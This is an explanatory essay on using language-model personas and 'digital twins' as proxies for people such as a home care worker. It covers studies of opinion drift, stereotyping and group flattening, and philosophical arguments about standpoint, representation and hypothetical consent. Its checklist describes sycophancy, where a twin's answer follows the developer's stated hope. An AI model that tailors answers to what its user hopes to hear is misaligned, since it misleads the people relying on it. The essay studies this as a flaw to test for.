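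Each debate had six personas, three on each side according to their own survey answers. Each persona spoke once in each of three rounds and answered the survey question privately before the debate and after each round. Across the six models, 41% to 50% of participants changed sides. The transcripts looked like deliberation, because speakers answered each other's points more often as the rounds went on and many gave reasons for both sides.

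The researchers then repeated the exercise as a "sealed monologue", in which each persona saw only its own earlier remarks. This time 39% to 44% changed sides. In five of the six models, the average number of the six personas on each side at the end differed from the debates by less than 0.5. Judge models from other companies rated the monologues at least as highly as the debates for justification, respect and concern for the common good. So a change of position or a thoughtful transcript doesn't show that the personas persuaded one another.

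In some rooms, the personas ended with a view that none of them had held at the start. With GPT-6 Luna, six personas who all preferred a better school curriculum to more childcare support all switched to childcare support. Luna usually gives that answer when it has no persona, which suggests that the personas reverted to the model's default. Other models and questions did not always follow this pattern, and debate had some influence in individual rooms. With GPT-6 Sol, debate mainly had an influence on the question that divided the personas most evenly.

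Adding the line "You support the [...] side" to the first-round prompt cut the share of GPT-6 Sol personas that changed sides from about half to 1% or less. The share fell in every other model too, to between 1% and 27%. The effect on GPT-6 Sol was about the same whether the researchers had assigned the persona's side or the persona had chosen it. When the researchers then hid the persona's own remarks before the final survey, many personas changed sides. Jang and colleagues can't say whether the personas were persuading themselves, staying consistent or treating the line as an instruction.

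### A test against a real deliberation

In 2017 a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The panel answered surveys before receiving information, after studying the arguments, and after a three-day session together. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the survey records of real respondents, matched to the panel's initial opinions, sex and age. They gave each agent its respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, had it read short summaries of both sides, and put it in a six-agent debate.

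The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side. For the last column, each agent's prompt also included its respondent's real first answer.

| | At first | After reading | After debate | After monologue | After debate, real answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
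| GPT-6 Luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

The real panel recommended resuming construction, but the ordinary debates ended with a majority for halting it, whichever model was used. All six models gave the real outcome correctly when asked directly, and giving the plant a fictional name brought none of them more than two points closer to the panel.

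The panel's share stayed nearly constant, but some members changed position. The proportion who were undecided fell from 35.8% to 3.3%. The committee didn't release individual records for the later surveys, so nobody can check which members changed position or compare each agent with its own respondent.

Telling the agents their respondents' real answers brought the final shares closer to the panel's, but mostly because the agents adopted the side they were told. When an agent had just chosen a different side, it ended on the side it was told in 88% to 100% of cases.

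In a further test, each agent read a short argument against its current position. On GPT-6 Sol, 18% of agents switched sides when the argument was labelled as another participant's, 34% when it was labelled as an expert's, 75% when it had no label, and 93% when it was labelled as the agent's own previous remark. The other models also switched most often when the argument was labelled as their own. A faulty summary of what Maria's twin said earlier could therefore do more damage than a persuasive opponent.

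The simulated debate was much more limited than three days with experts and moderators, and each twin had only five facts about the person it represented. Jang and colleagues also turned off the models' extended reasoning. A more detailed twin on a stronger model might do better, but it would still need the monologue test before anyone could attribute a change of position to the debate.

### Checks before using an answer

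The developer can test for each source separately.

| Source | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Fix the number of runs in advance, start each in a new conversation and report the full count | The runs split, or the developer reports only one of them |
| Wording and order | Rephrase the draft, reorder the options and the facts about Maria, and ask whether she would reject it as well as whether she would accept it | The verdict depends on the version |
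| Sycophancy | Say in one version that the developer hopes for a yes and in another that the developer hopes for a no, then remove words such as "cooperative" from her profile | The answer follows the stated hope or the adjective |
| Drift | Ask privately after every round, repeat the discussion as a sealed monologue, and ask again with the twin's own remarks hidden | The twin moves just as far without the other participants |

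To learn how much variation to expect from a person, the developer can ask some care workers the same question about the draft twice, ten days apart, and compare how often they switch answers with how often the twins do. A twin that switches much less often than the care workers also fails to match them.

A proxy's response to framing should also be compared with people's, since a persuasive introduction moves people too. In another test by Bang and colleagues, news-style introductions shifted people's views on related spending by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. Personas given only a demographic and political profile shifted by 0.64 standard deviations on Qwen and 0.45 on Gemma.

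### Stable but wrong

Except for the comparison with care workers, the developer can run all of these checks without involving anyone outside the office. The checks can therefore show that a twin is unreliable, but not that it is right about Maria. A model that consistently reproduces a stereotype of care workers would pass most of them easily. For the same reason, the small differences between GPT-5-mini's runs in the matched European study were not evidence that it represented the individuals accurately.

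Bang and colleagues found that making personas more stable can make them more stereotyped. When they lowered the temperature until ordinary Qwen personas were about as consistent as people, the personas within each political party converged on the same pattern of answers. The error in how the personas' opinions fitted together rose to between 2.24 and 2.54, compared with 1.10 between two samples of real people.

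Bang and colleagues' own method did better, with an error of 1.68 at 95% of human reliability. It gives each persona lasting peculiarities, such as how closely the person follows politics, which values matter to them, and whether they are more conservative on taxes than others who share their general politics. But the software draws these traits at random. This is reasonable for simulating a population, and Bang and colleagues say that the traits do not match individual respondents. A persona of Maria made this way would hold steady views because of random traits unrelated to her.

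The twins in the study of news sharing had a similar fault. Real people were split almost evenly between articles with 20 likes and articles with 2,000, but 99% of their twins favoured the articles with 2,000. Making those twins more consistent would only have made them repeat the error more reliably.

If a twin's sampling noise is independent of people's answers, one run of the twin correlates with those answers at $\sqrt{R}$ times the correlation that the average of many runs would reach, where $R$ is the correlation between two runs. At $R=0.3$ the factor is 0.55, so removing the noise could nearly double the correlation. But if the average of many runs correlates with people's answers at only 0.2, so will a perfectly stable twin.

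## Simulating marginalized standpoints

The megastudy's twins were less accurate for people with lower incomes and less education. An argument from standpoint epistemology, a branch of feminist philosophy that studies how a person's place in society affects what they can know, gives us reason to expect a result like this. If that argument is right, a model will miss the most about people whom others already overlook.

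### What people know from their social position

Standpoint epistemology grew out of Marxism. Hegel thought the relation between master and slave was easier to understand from the slave's side, and Marx argued something similar about industrial workers. Hartsock (1983), in *The Feminist Standpoint*, extended the argument to women, whose work providing for households and raising children made their lives systematically different from men's.

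The sociologist Dorothy Smith made a version of the argument that closely fits Maria's job. As Harding (1993) recounts in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, Smith observed that women do most of the work of looking after bodies, which frees men in ruling groups for abstract work. The better women do this work, the less those men notice that it is work. In 1986, the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins described Black women who worked as domestic servants in white American homes as "outsiders within" because they saw these families up close without ever belonging to them. A care worker in a client's home is in a somewhat similar position.

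Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, identify three claims that standpoint theorists generally share. First, what people are in a position to know depends on their history and social situation. Second, people achieve a standpoint by reflecting together on an oppressive arrangement and resisting it. Third, people who have achieved a standpoint often know more about certain subjects than others do. Maria has a standpoint on the draft in the everyday sense, but she might not have one in this narrower sense.

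When the agency reprimanded Maria for leaving a client early, for instance, she may have concluded that she needed to work faster. Suppose she tells this story at a meeting of night-shift workers, and five of them have similar stories. They compare rotas and find that the agency leaves no time for travel or emergencies. They now blame the scheduling for visits cut short, where the agency blamed the worker, so they read the developer's draft differently. Nobody at the meeting knew beforehand that the scheduling was at fault, although they all had the relevant experience.

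Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, stresses that membership of a marginalized group does not automatically give anyone better knowledge, and that its members need not share an essential nature. Whether a social position helps with a particular question has to be established case by case. The workers are probably better judges of how the agency will use reports because of the meeting, but they learn nothing from it about how often the assistant's sensors misfire.

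### The objection to learning from text

These claims support an argument against using models as proxies for people like Maria:

1. Some of what care workers know comes from doing the work, and much of it never gets written down. Wylie explicitly includes tacit knowledge, which people use without putting it into words.
2. Managers, inspectors and relatives write much of the text that does exist about care workers.
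3. Care workers turn their experience into a standpoint by comparing it, arguing about it and acting on it together.
4. A language model learns from text. It does no care work and takes no part in these discussions.
5. A proxy for a care worker will therefore lack what nobody wrote down, mistake some outsiders' descriptions for the workers' own, and know nothing of what the workers have yet to work out.

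The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright has challenged the third step, arguing that requiring people to achieve a standpoint can become a dogmatic excuse for excluding some of them. In *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, Milanovich replies that without this requirement the theory can no longer be used to criticize the social structures that shape what people believe, including what oppressed people believe. But the objection to proxies would still apply without the third step, since the first two already raise problems for proxies.

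The objection's weak point is the move from its fourth step to its fifth. Someone can report a standpoint without having achieved it, as a secretary does when taking minutes. If care workers have published their complaints about scheduling, a model can repeat them accurately. So the objection doesn't show that a model must be wrong about care workers in general. It is strongest where the written record is thin or the question is new.

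### Interests that nobody has articulated

Mansbridge's 1999 argument about likeness leads to much the same conclusion. She asked whether Black voters should prefer Black representatives and women should prefer women, and her answer was a "contingent yes." She thought shared experience matters most in certain circumstances, two of which apply to Maria.

People's interests are "uncrystallized" when an issue is so new that candidates have no stated positions for voters to compare. A representative who has lived as her voters have is then more likely to react as they would. Mansbridge's example was Carol Moseley Braun, the only Black member of the US Senate in 1993. The Senate was about to renew a design patent for an emblem containing the Confederate flag, an issue that had played no part in her election campaign. She objected and persuaded the Senate to reverse course.

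An assistant that reports on care workers is a similarly new issue. There may be plenty of text about cameras and time clocks in care work, but no union has had years to form a policy on a machine that listens in bedrooms, so a proxy has to extrapolate.

The other circumstance is mistrust of outsiders, which leads people to speak more freely to someone who shares their experience. This affects Maria's twin because it is built from visit notes and staff surveys she wrote for her employer. If she was careful about what she told the agency, the developer has built a proxy for how she speaks when she is guarded.

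### Groups as outsiders imagine them

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, tested part of this argument. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as members of a group, while others answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers then instructed four models to speak from the perspective of each identity and collected 100 answers from each model to each question for each identity.

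Wang and colleagues tested whether the models' answers were closer to the members' own answers or to the outsiders' imitations. They used six measures, including shared words and similarity of meaning, which gave 24 comparisons across the four models. On the question of what it is like to be a member of the group in America today, the models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, they were closer to the imitations in 27 of 48 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 32 of 48 for non-binary people. GPT-4, writing about immigration as a person with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border.

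The highest figure, 23 out of 24, was for White people, which marginalization alone doesn't explain. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people seldom mention their own race in writing, whereas other people do mention it. Others also often write about blind and non-binary people, but for different reasons. In either case, the model learns to associate the label with what outsiders write. The effect did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic or to rephrase one more positively.

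Wang and colleagues also found that the models flattened groups, giving a narrower range of answers than real members did on nearly every measure. This narrowing hides subgroups. For example, the models often wrote about non-binary people whose pronouns others ignore, while real respondents explained that not all non-binary people use the same pronouns. When the team raised GPT-4's temperature to get more variety, the text became gibberish before it was as varied in meaning as people's answers.

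Their third concern was essentializing, or treating an identity as a fixed set of characteristics. GPT-4 opened some replies with "Hey girl!" or "Oh, honey" when told to speak as a Black woman. Developers sometimes add such identities only to get a wider range of reactions to a product. Wang and colleagues tried this with three questions and found that they could get the widest range from every model without using race, gender, age or disability. Random personal details, such as owning a cat called George, usually worked better.

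All four models date from 2023. Wang and colleagues expect the problems to persist as long as developers train models to predict online text, which rarely records who wrote it. They make no such prediction for models trained in other ways. Their prompts also gave the model only an identity. A twin built from a long interview draws on the person's own words, which should reduce the first problem.

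### A union's stance without its arguments

Demographic groups are an imperfect test of standpoint epistemology because being a woman or having impaired vision doesn't mean someone has achieved a standpoint. A labour union is a better test because its members meet, compare incidents and decide together what to demand, and they often publish the result.

US federal agencies must publish most proposed regulations, invite public comments and respond to the significant ones. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million of these comments from 2016 to 2026. For 558 proposals, they compared real comments with what five models wrote when asked how the rule should change. They also had the models write in seven roles, including an industry group, a law firm and a labour union.

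The models imitated the commenters' style well, but only 18–30% of their claims matched a claim that a real person had made. The next table compares the kinds of claims that people and one of the models made.

| Share of claims | Human commenters | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend modifying the proposal | 43.8% | 85.9% |
| Argue from procedure | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Argue from values | 26.6% | 4.5% |
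| Argue from experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |

Only 5.1% of the models' claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30.4% of human claims. About three quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, but only 6% of the models' did.

Assigning roles changed the models' stance more than their arguments. A model writing as a union took a different position but still argued mainly from procedure and economics. With roles, the share of GPT-5's claims that matched a claim made by a person rose only from 18.1% to 20.3%. GPT-5 covered 60.4% of the claims people had made, up from 37.8%, mostly because it wrote several times as many claims. When GPT-5 and a union commenter addressed the same point, they agreed 61% of the time without roles and 56% with them.

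Those scores pool the output from all seven roles, so they only roughly measure how well the union role did. Union positions also found little support among other human commenters, though more than in the models' output. And the best models of late 2026 are considerably stronger than GPT-5. Still, the result suggests that models can fail even where a standpoint has been written down, since unions had been filing public comments on federal rules for years. Spangher and colleagues suspect that the legal language of a proposed rule pulls the model towards writing like lawyers and officials. If they are right, showing a care worker's proxy the developer's draft may push the proxy towards the developer's way of thinking.

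### Interviews with simulated participants

A benchmark can count missing claims but may not show why a plausible answer is wrong. Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024), in *Simulacrum of Stories*, had 19 researchers who interview people for a living repeat one of their own studies with GPT-4 Turbo playing the participant, and compare its answers with a transcript of a real interview.

Many researchers were at first surprised by how much the model's answers resembled what their participants had told them, but differences emerged over several questions. One who studies AI in the workplace noticed that the simulated worker mixed workers' views with management's, and listed benefits that managers believe in but workers don't necessarily experience. Another pointed out that a simulated Uber driver could sound quite different depending on whether the model had learned more from a drivers' forum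 or from the company's testimonials, and that there was no way to tell which.

In a study of dementia care, an occupational therapist first gave the textbook answer that staff try not to separate residents with dementia from the others. On the fourth day, the therapist admitted that they often have to. The researcher thought a model would give only the first answer. Maria's visit notes may have the same fault if they record what the agency's rules require but not what she does when two clients need her at once.

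The researchers knew which participant was simulated, and most were sceptical before they began. They also used short persona prompts, not twins. But they knew these communities well enough to notice errors that a general reader would probably miss. This is worrying for a developer who has never worked in home care, because the answers they find most convincing may be the ones that match what outsiders already believe.

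### Human spokespeople and their limits

Human spokespeople can also fail to speak for their group. In the 2020 essay *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò accepts the basic claims of standpoint epistemology but criticizes a common way of applying them, in which people in a meeting defer to whoever there belongs to a marginalized group. Education, money and connections largely determine who gets into the room, so this person is often among the most advantaged members of the group. Deferring to them may do nothing for the members who aren't there. Táíwò also doubts that suffering reliably teaches people anything.

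This is a serious problem for the developer's consultation, which meets in the afternoon. The care worker who attends may be a union official who hasn't worked a night shift in ten years. A model trained on posts by thousands of care workers draws on far more testimony than she does, including from people who would never speak at a meeting. It could be a better guide than she is to what care workers think if its output reflected that variety, but the results from Wang and colleagues and from *DOCKET* give reason to doubt that it would. She also has advantages that don't depend on how much she knows. She can ask her colleagues about a new clause, and they can complain about her or send someone else.

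As an alternative to deference, Táíwò favours building things with the people affected, rather than finding them a better spokesperson. His example is Flint, Michigan, where residents worked with outside scientists to show that their water was poisoned. A model might help care workers as those scientists helped Flint's residents, for instance by checking whether the schedules in hundreds of rotas are feasible.

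Another defence of proxies comes from standpoint theory itself. Harding argues that anyone can start their thinking from marginalized lives, as Hegel did when he analysed the master-slave relation from the slave's standpoint without being a slave. On her account, the questions come from these lives, but the answers may be found elsewhere, for instance in what policymakers do. Her argument doesn't obviously rule out a machine starting from marginalized lives too. A model given care workers' accounts might well ask the developer, "Who sets the rota?", which is a better question than how quickly to report a short visit.

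Fazelpour and Fleisher agree that people outside a group can achieve its standpoint, but only by taking part in shared inquiry with its members and gaining experience of resisting the relevant oppression. A model that has processed Maria's files has done neither. A model that took part in the workers' meetings for a year is a harder case, because it could contribute to the inquiry but would have nothing at stake in the resistance. Even if it achieved the standpoint, it would still need the workers' authorization to speak for them.

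### A view from everywhere

In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) suggests that a language model might approach impartiality by combining identities instead of removing them, which Neuman calls a "view from everywhere". The philosopher John Rawls had asked people to choose principles of justice as if they did not know their own class, race, sex or talents, so that nobody could favour themselves. Critics replied that people can't forget who they are, and that someone who sets aside their race may also set aside what they know about racism. Neuman thinks a model might avoid these problems because it has no such identity to forget, and its training text includes many people's accounts of their lives.

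Neuman offers this as a hypothesis to test and acknowledges rival explanations. A model that sounds impartial might be averaging the opinions in its training text, repeating those of educated professionals, or using the careful language its developers rewarded. In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) reject the phrase altogether. They argue that a model's output always comes from a particular position, shaped by the training text, the people who rated its answers, the company's instructions and the current conversation. This seems to describe Maria's twin better, since the twin answers the developer's questions in a conversation the developer set up.

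Neuman is more cautious about personas. A model might copy a group's vocabulary, match its average opinions, or reproduce how its members weigh competing considerations and disagree with each other. Neuman thinks only the last would justify treating a persona as a serious simulation of how people in that position reason. The personas in *DOCKET* mostly copied the vocabulary and changed sides.

Neuman would still let policymakers use personas to anticipate objections and find out whom a proposal might burden, provided researchers have checked the personas against real people. But Neuman calls it "technocratic ventriloquism" when a government that has a duty to consult a community asks a model what the community would say instead. This cannot meet the duty, because people have political standing as well as opinions.

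### What better data could fix

Some of the failures look fixable. Developers could train models on text whose authors are known, so that the models learn what blind people write and not only what others write about them. Current models may already have learned some of this. When Wang and colleagues replaced "Black man" or "Black woman" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the answers usually moved closer to those of real Black respondents, though not all the way. This method can't be used for traits that a name doesn't indicate, such as being blind or working nights.

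Giving a model relevant facts also helps. When Spangher and colleagues let GPT-5 draw on evidence from human comments about other rules, the share of its claims that matched real ones rose from 18.1% to 24.7%, a bigger gain than from assigning roles. But the share of people's claims that the model covered fell from 37.8% to 28.6%. The developer could similarly supply grievance records, union minutes and posts from care workers' forums, though workers who never post anything would still be missing. Someone would also have to decide how much weight to give each source, and Neuman points out that there is no neutral way to do this.

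Tacit knowledge is harder to collect, but not always impossible. One of the researchers in the interview study said that participants gradually became able to describe their daily routines as they talked. A patient interviewer whom Maria trusts could probably get her to explain how she decides which client can wait. More staff surveys from the agency would not help, because she would answer the next one just as carefully.

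No dataset contains conclusions that the care workers haven't reached. A capable model given five years of rotas might detect the scheduling fault before any of them did, and telling them about it would be useful. But at that point the finding would be a theory about care workers generated by the model. At a meeting, the workers could test it against what happens on their rounds and perhaps reject it. If they accepted it, they could make fixing the fault their own demand to the agency, or trade that demand for longer visits.

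## Whether predicted assent has the force of consent

Suppose better data and better models removed all of these faults. A future twin knows Maria's rounds as well as she does and always predicts correctly what she would say if asked. The developer gives it the latest draft, and it predicts that she would say yes. Maria is asleep, and nobody has told her about the draft.

Actual consent releases people from duties, as Dougherty writes in *Consent* (2021). It is less clear that correctly predicting that Maria would consent also releases them.

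### A yes that nobody thought or said

Philosophers disagree about whether consent is an attitude or an act. Alexander, Hurd and Westen, in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, argue that it is an attitude, and that it can change what other people may do even if nobody else learns of it. Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, argues that consent requires public behaviour, and that when the stakes are high this behaviour must be communication. One reason to require behaviour is that people who want permission need a way to tell whether they have it. On a hybrid view, consent requires both the attitude and the behaviour.

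The views give different answers about some cases, but they agree about Maria's.

| What consent is | Maria privately accepts the draft but tells nobody | Maria says yes to her manager but inwardly objects | Maria has never heard of the draft but would say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attitude | Consent | No consent | No consent |
| Behaviour | No consent | Consent, unless pressure from the manager invalidates it | No consent |
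| Both | No consent | No consent | No consent |

On the attitude view, if Maria had read the draft and privately accepted it, the twin's output would be good evidence of her consent. An overheard remark to her sister would be evidence too, but in both cases the permission would come from what she thought. *The Case for Consent Pluralism* argues that no single kind of consent is the only one that gives permission, so an attitude may be enough in some settings and not in others. Pluralism still doesn't help the developer, since every candidate for consent is something that actually happens.

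Someone who thinks consent is an attitude could reply that Maria may already have the right attitude without having heard of the draft. Perhaps she has long been willing for the agency to learn about missed doses. If this counts as consent, the twin is reporting her consent rather than predicting it. This is probably the best way to get from a forecast to real consent, but it is limited. Maria could be willing for the agency to learn about missed doses without being willing to have a machine listen for them, and few people have a settled attitude to a product they have never heard of.

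### Dworkin on contracts that nobody made

A forecast of someone's assent might have the force of consent even if it isn't consent. Political philosophers have long hoped that hypothetical agreement could have this force, because few citizens ever agreed to be governed. Rawls's imagined choice of principles is a well-known example of such an agreement.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker kind of contract. When people sign a real contract, their agreement is itself a reason to hold them to the terms, even if they misjudged their own interests. A hypothetical agreement adds nothing to whatever reasons people would have had for agreeing.

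In one of Dworkin's examples, two people playing poker discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand. The other is about to win and refuses. The first player can say, perhaps truthfully, "You would have agreed to this if we had discussed it before we started." But this only points out that abandoning the hand is fair and sensible. If the second player can answer the argument about fairness, the appeal to a hypothetical agreement has no further force.

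Sometimes a hypothetical agreement isn't even a sign of fairness. The second player might have agreed to the rule only because he badly wanted a game and the other player insisted. In that case, Dworkin says, he is lucky that nobody raised the point. A perfect twin might likewise predict that Maria would accept the draft only because she can't afford to lose shifts. The agency wouldn't be justified in treating her as if she had given in just because she would have done so under pressure.

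It also matters when the person would have agreed. Suppose that on Monday you would have accepted $100 for a painting, and on Tuesday you discover that it is valuable. Dworkin points out that a court could not fairly make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Similarly, a forecast of what Maria would have accepted before the workers compared their rotas does not bind her afterwards, even if it is correct.

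### Justifying a rule without binding anyone

Cynthia Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, agrees that hypothetical consent cannot bind people or license anyone to coerce them. If a man weeds her garden uninvited and then demands $25 because she would have agreed to that price, she owes him nothing. But she thinks this objection doesn't apply to many contract theorists, who use hypothetical consent to show that a principle is justified. Showing that a particular person must obey the principle takes a further argument. The government of Canada may be legitimate, for example, although an American at home doesn't have to follow its laws.

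Stark also denies that the hypothetical agreement is only a colourful way of presenting other reasons. People in a diverse society often share no moral outlook from which to judge a principle. For a theorist like Rawls, the fact that suitably idealized people would choose the principle then makes it just, much as a fair coin toss makes its result fair.

Stark's account is probably the most favorable to virtual bargaining between simulated parties. It allows that a simulated agreement could in principle help to justify a rule for the care assistant. But the people in her account are fully rational, have whatever motives the theorist gives them, and on some versions lack any information that might bias them. The twin, by contrast, predicts what Maria would say as she is, tired and worried about her employer. To turn it into one of Stark's hypothetical choosers, the developer would have to remove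 much of what makes it a twin of Maria.

Even a good justification would not make the arrangement voluntary. Stark gives the example of surgeons operating on an unwilling patient, which isn't voluntary surgery even if the patient has every reason to have the operation. Similarly, the developer may be able to tell Maria that the rule is justified, but not that she agreed to it.

### What a forecast can respect

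Dworkin made one exception that a defender of proxies could use against him. A doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and there is every reason to think he would agree to a transfusion. His likely agreement helps to justify the transfusion, even if he later converts to a religion that forbids it and then condemns the doctor. Dworkin argues that the man's will already inclined towards the transfusion, so he lost nothing when the doctor didn't consult him. A defender could reply that, if the twin is right, Maria's will also inclines towards the draft, so she loses nothing by not being consulted.

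Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, suggests asking why actual consent matters in a given case, and then whether hypothetical consent would serve the same purpose. Hypothetical water is useless to a thirsty person because it doesn't quench thirst, but something hypothetical can serve some other purposes.

Enoch imagines five patients who will die without a transfusion. Two are Christian Scientists who reject transfusions on religious grounds, and two would refuse because they are terrified of needles. In each pair, one patient is conscious and the other is not. The fifth patient is unconscious and would accept.

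Enoch thinks a doctor may treat the fifth patient, and also the unconscious patient who fears needles, even though he would have refused if awake. Treating the unconscious Christian Scientist is more troubling. Her faith is central to who she is, whereas the other patient may see his fear as something to overcome. Acting against her faith stops her from living by her deepest commitments, which Enoch calls alienation. A forecast can help a doctor avoid this by identifying those commitments while she is unconscious.

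The example also answers part of Dworkin's objection. A critic could say that the fifth patient's reasons for accepting, such as wanting to see her children again, already justify the transfusion, and that her hypothetical consent adds nothing. Enoch replies that the doctor doesn't need to know whether she wants to live for her children or to finish a philosophy paper, only that she would accept. So a reliable forecast could matter morally even if the twin could not explain it.

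Autonomy can also matter because some decisions are a person's own to make, a concern Enoch calls sovereignty. He describes a daughter who refuses to pass the salt because she worries about her parent's health, even though the parent understands the risk and insists on having it. The choice doesn't involve anyone's deepest commitments, but she still does something wrong because the decision was her parent's to make. Enoch thinks hypothetical consent does nothing for sovereignty. Other people respect a person's sovereignty by following the decision that person actually makes.

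So Enoch could accept that the draft's fit with Maria's deep commitments counts in its favour, and that imposing it on her would be less serious than imposing it on a colleague who objects on principle to machines in clients' bedrooms. But the draft is a rule that other people would enforce against her, and Enoch thinks sovereignty is especially important in politics. People ruled by a dictator would lack sovereignty even if the dictator governed in line with their deep commitments.

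A person's commitments can also differ from the answer they would give. Enoch considers a weak-willed Christian Scientist who believes as firmly as anyone but would ask for the transfusion when faced with death. If the man is unconscious, Enoch isn't sure whether the doctor should follow his faith or the answer he would give, and suspects that both count. Maria might similarly accept the draft under pressure while believing that nobody should listen in on clients. A twin built to predict her answers and a twin built to infer her values could then both be right and give the developer opposite advice.

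### When it would be wrong to refuse

In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, David Estlund (2005) argues that people can be bound as if they had consented when it would be wrong of them to refuse. He calls this normative consent, and it doesn't depend on a prediction that they would consent. In his example, a flight attendant who is trying to help the injured after a plane crash tells a passenger called Joe to do as she says. It would be wrong of Joe to refuse, and Estlund thinks he can't escape her authority by refusing anyway. Most people accept that consent sometimes fails to count, for example when someone gives it under duress. Estlund argues that a wrongful refusal can fail to count too, which leaves Joe under her authority just as if he had agreed.

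*Against Normative Consent* (2016) gives the example of someone who needs your car to get urgent medical attention. You may have a duty to let them use it.

Even a perfect forecast of Maria's answer is irrelevant to this theory. If it would be wrong for her to refuse the draft, normative consent may bind her even if the twin predicts that she would refuse. If she is entitled to refuse, normative consent doesn't apply, even if the twin predicts that she would agree.

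The developer might argue that Maria has no right to refuse because a client who misses insulin could die. This may be a good reason to have some rule about reports, but the developer would have to show that she is wrong to refuse this one. She could reasonably hold out for a version where the assistant tells the worker first. Estlund also accepts that some wrongful refusals are still binding. Even if you ought to let someone touch you, they normally may not do so until you actually consent. The draft is more like that case than Joe's, because it mainly concerns what a machine may do to Maria, whereas the flight attendant wants Joe to follow instructions.

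### Patients who cannot speak

The case for relying on prediction is strongest in medicine. Doctors often have to treat patients who can't make decisions, and the right treatment may depend on whether the patient would prefer a longer life or a more comfortable one. Under the standard of substituted judgment, a surrogate, often a relative, tries to decide as the patient would have decided. Many bioethicists see this as a way to respect the autonomy the patient once had.

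Relatives who act as surrogates are not especially good at predicting patients' preferences. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, cite a 2006 review of tests with hypothetical cases, in which surrogates' predictions were less than 70% accurate. Many surrogates also find the responsibility very stressful, and some patients have nobody to act as one.

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey large numbers of people about the treatment they would want if they lost the capacity to decide, and an algorithm would use the results to predict a patient's preference from demographic facts. The predictor is effectively a demographic persona for medical decisions, and critics objected that using it doesn't respect the patient as an individual.

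In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend the personalized patient preference predictor (P4) they proposed in 2024. The P4 would be a language model fine-tuned on material by or about one patient, such as interviews, health records, emails or perhaps social media posts. The proposal drew fifteen responses in a single journal, many of them critical.

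Starke and Jox worry that such a model might repeat the most common view in its original training data in the patient's favourite phrases. The megastudy gives this worry some support, since its twins resembled demographic personas more than the actual people. Earp and colleagues reply that this is a technical problem and that only tests can show how serious it would be.

The deeper objection would apply even to a perfect model. Starke and Jox point out that a prediction can be right by chance, and argue that respecting autonomy also requires understanding the patient's reasons, which they think only another autonomous agent can fully do. They also doubt that keeping a human surrogate in charge would help, because few relatives would feel able to overrule a system known to be more accurate than they are.

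Earp and colleagues answer that the P4 would only supply information. If a family knows that a grandfather would not want treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, they can respect his wishes without knowing his reasons. The model might also find evidence that relatives can judge for themselves, such as an old email in which he said he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate. Families could ignore the prediction or decline to use the system. Earp and colleagues concede that relatives might still feel pressure to use it, and recommend small, controlled trials first.

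This reply seems right for these patients. The grandfather can't decide, so the family has to choose between a better guess and a worse one. Even if Starke and Jox are right that using a model can't fully respect his autonomy, the information it provides could help the people trying to respect it.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker than it may look. Starke and Jox later helped to build a prototype with somewhat different machine-learning methods, and its accuracy reached up to 70.6%, about the same as that of relatives. Earp and colleagues hope for higher accuracy, which they say would be much better than that of most human surrogates, because the first version of the interview study by Park and colleagues reported about 85%. But the 85% was adjusted for how consistent people were in their own answers, and the figure for relatives was not. Without the adjustment, the interview proxies in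 the 2026 revision were right about as often as relatives. These proxies answered survey questions, so the P4 could do better or worse on medical ones.

The P4 is meant to predict the choice that best fits a patient's values, even if the patient would not have agreed to it. Earp and colleagues took this position after a critic asked whether the P4 should predict that choice or the one the patient would make. They don't want doctors to withhold an intravenous drug merely because a morbid fear of needles would have led the patient to refuse it. Their strongest case for prediction is therefore close to Enoch's concern with alienation, and leaves sovereignty aside because the patient can no longer exercise it.

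Earp and colleagues also welcome a suggestion that would give patients more control. While patients still have the capacity to decide, the P4 could save them work by using its predictions to fill in an advance directive, the document that says how they want doctors to treat them later. The patients could then correct and approve it, so the instructions would still be their own.

### People who could simply be asked

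Like an unconscious patient, Maria can't be asked while she sleeps in the afternoon, but she will wake up long before anyone needs to settle the rule. The developer also chose to hold the consultation when night workers sleep, and so can't use their absence to justify relying on forecasts.

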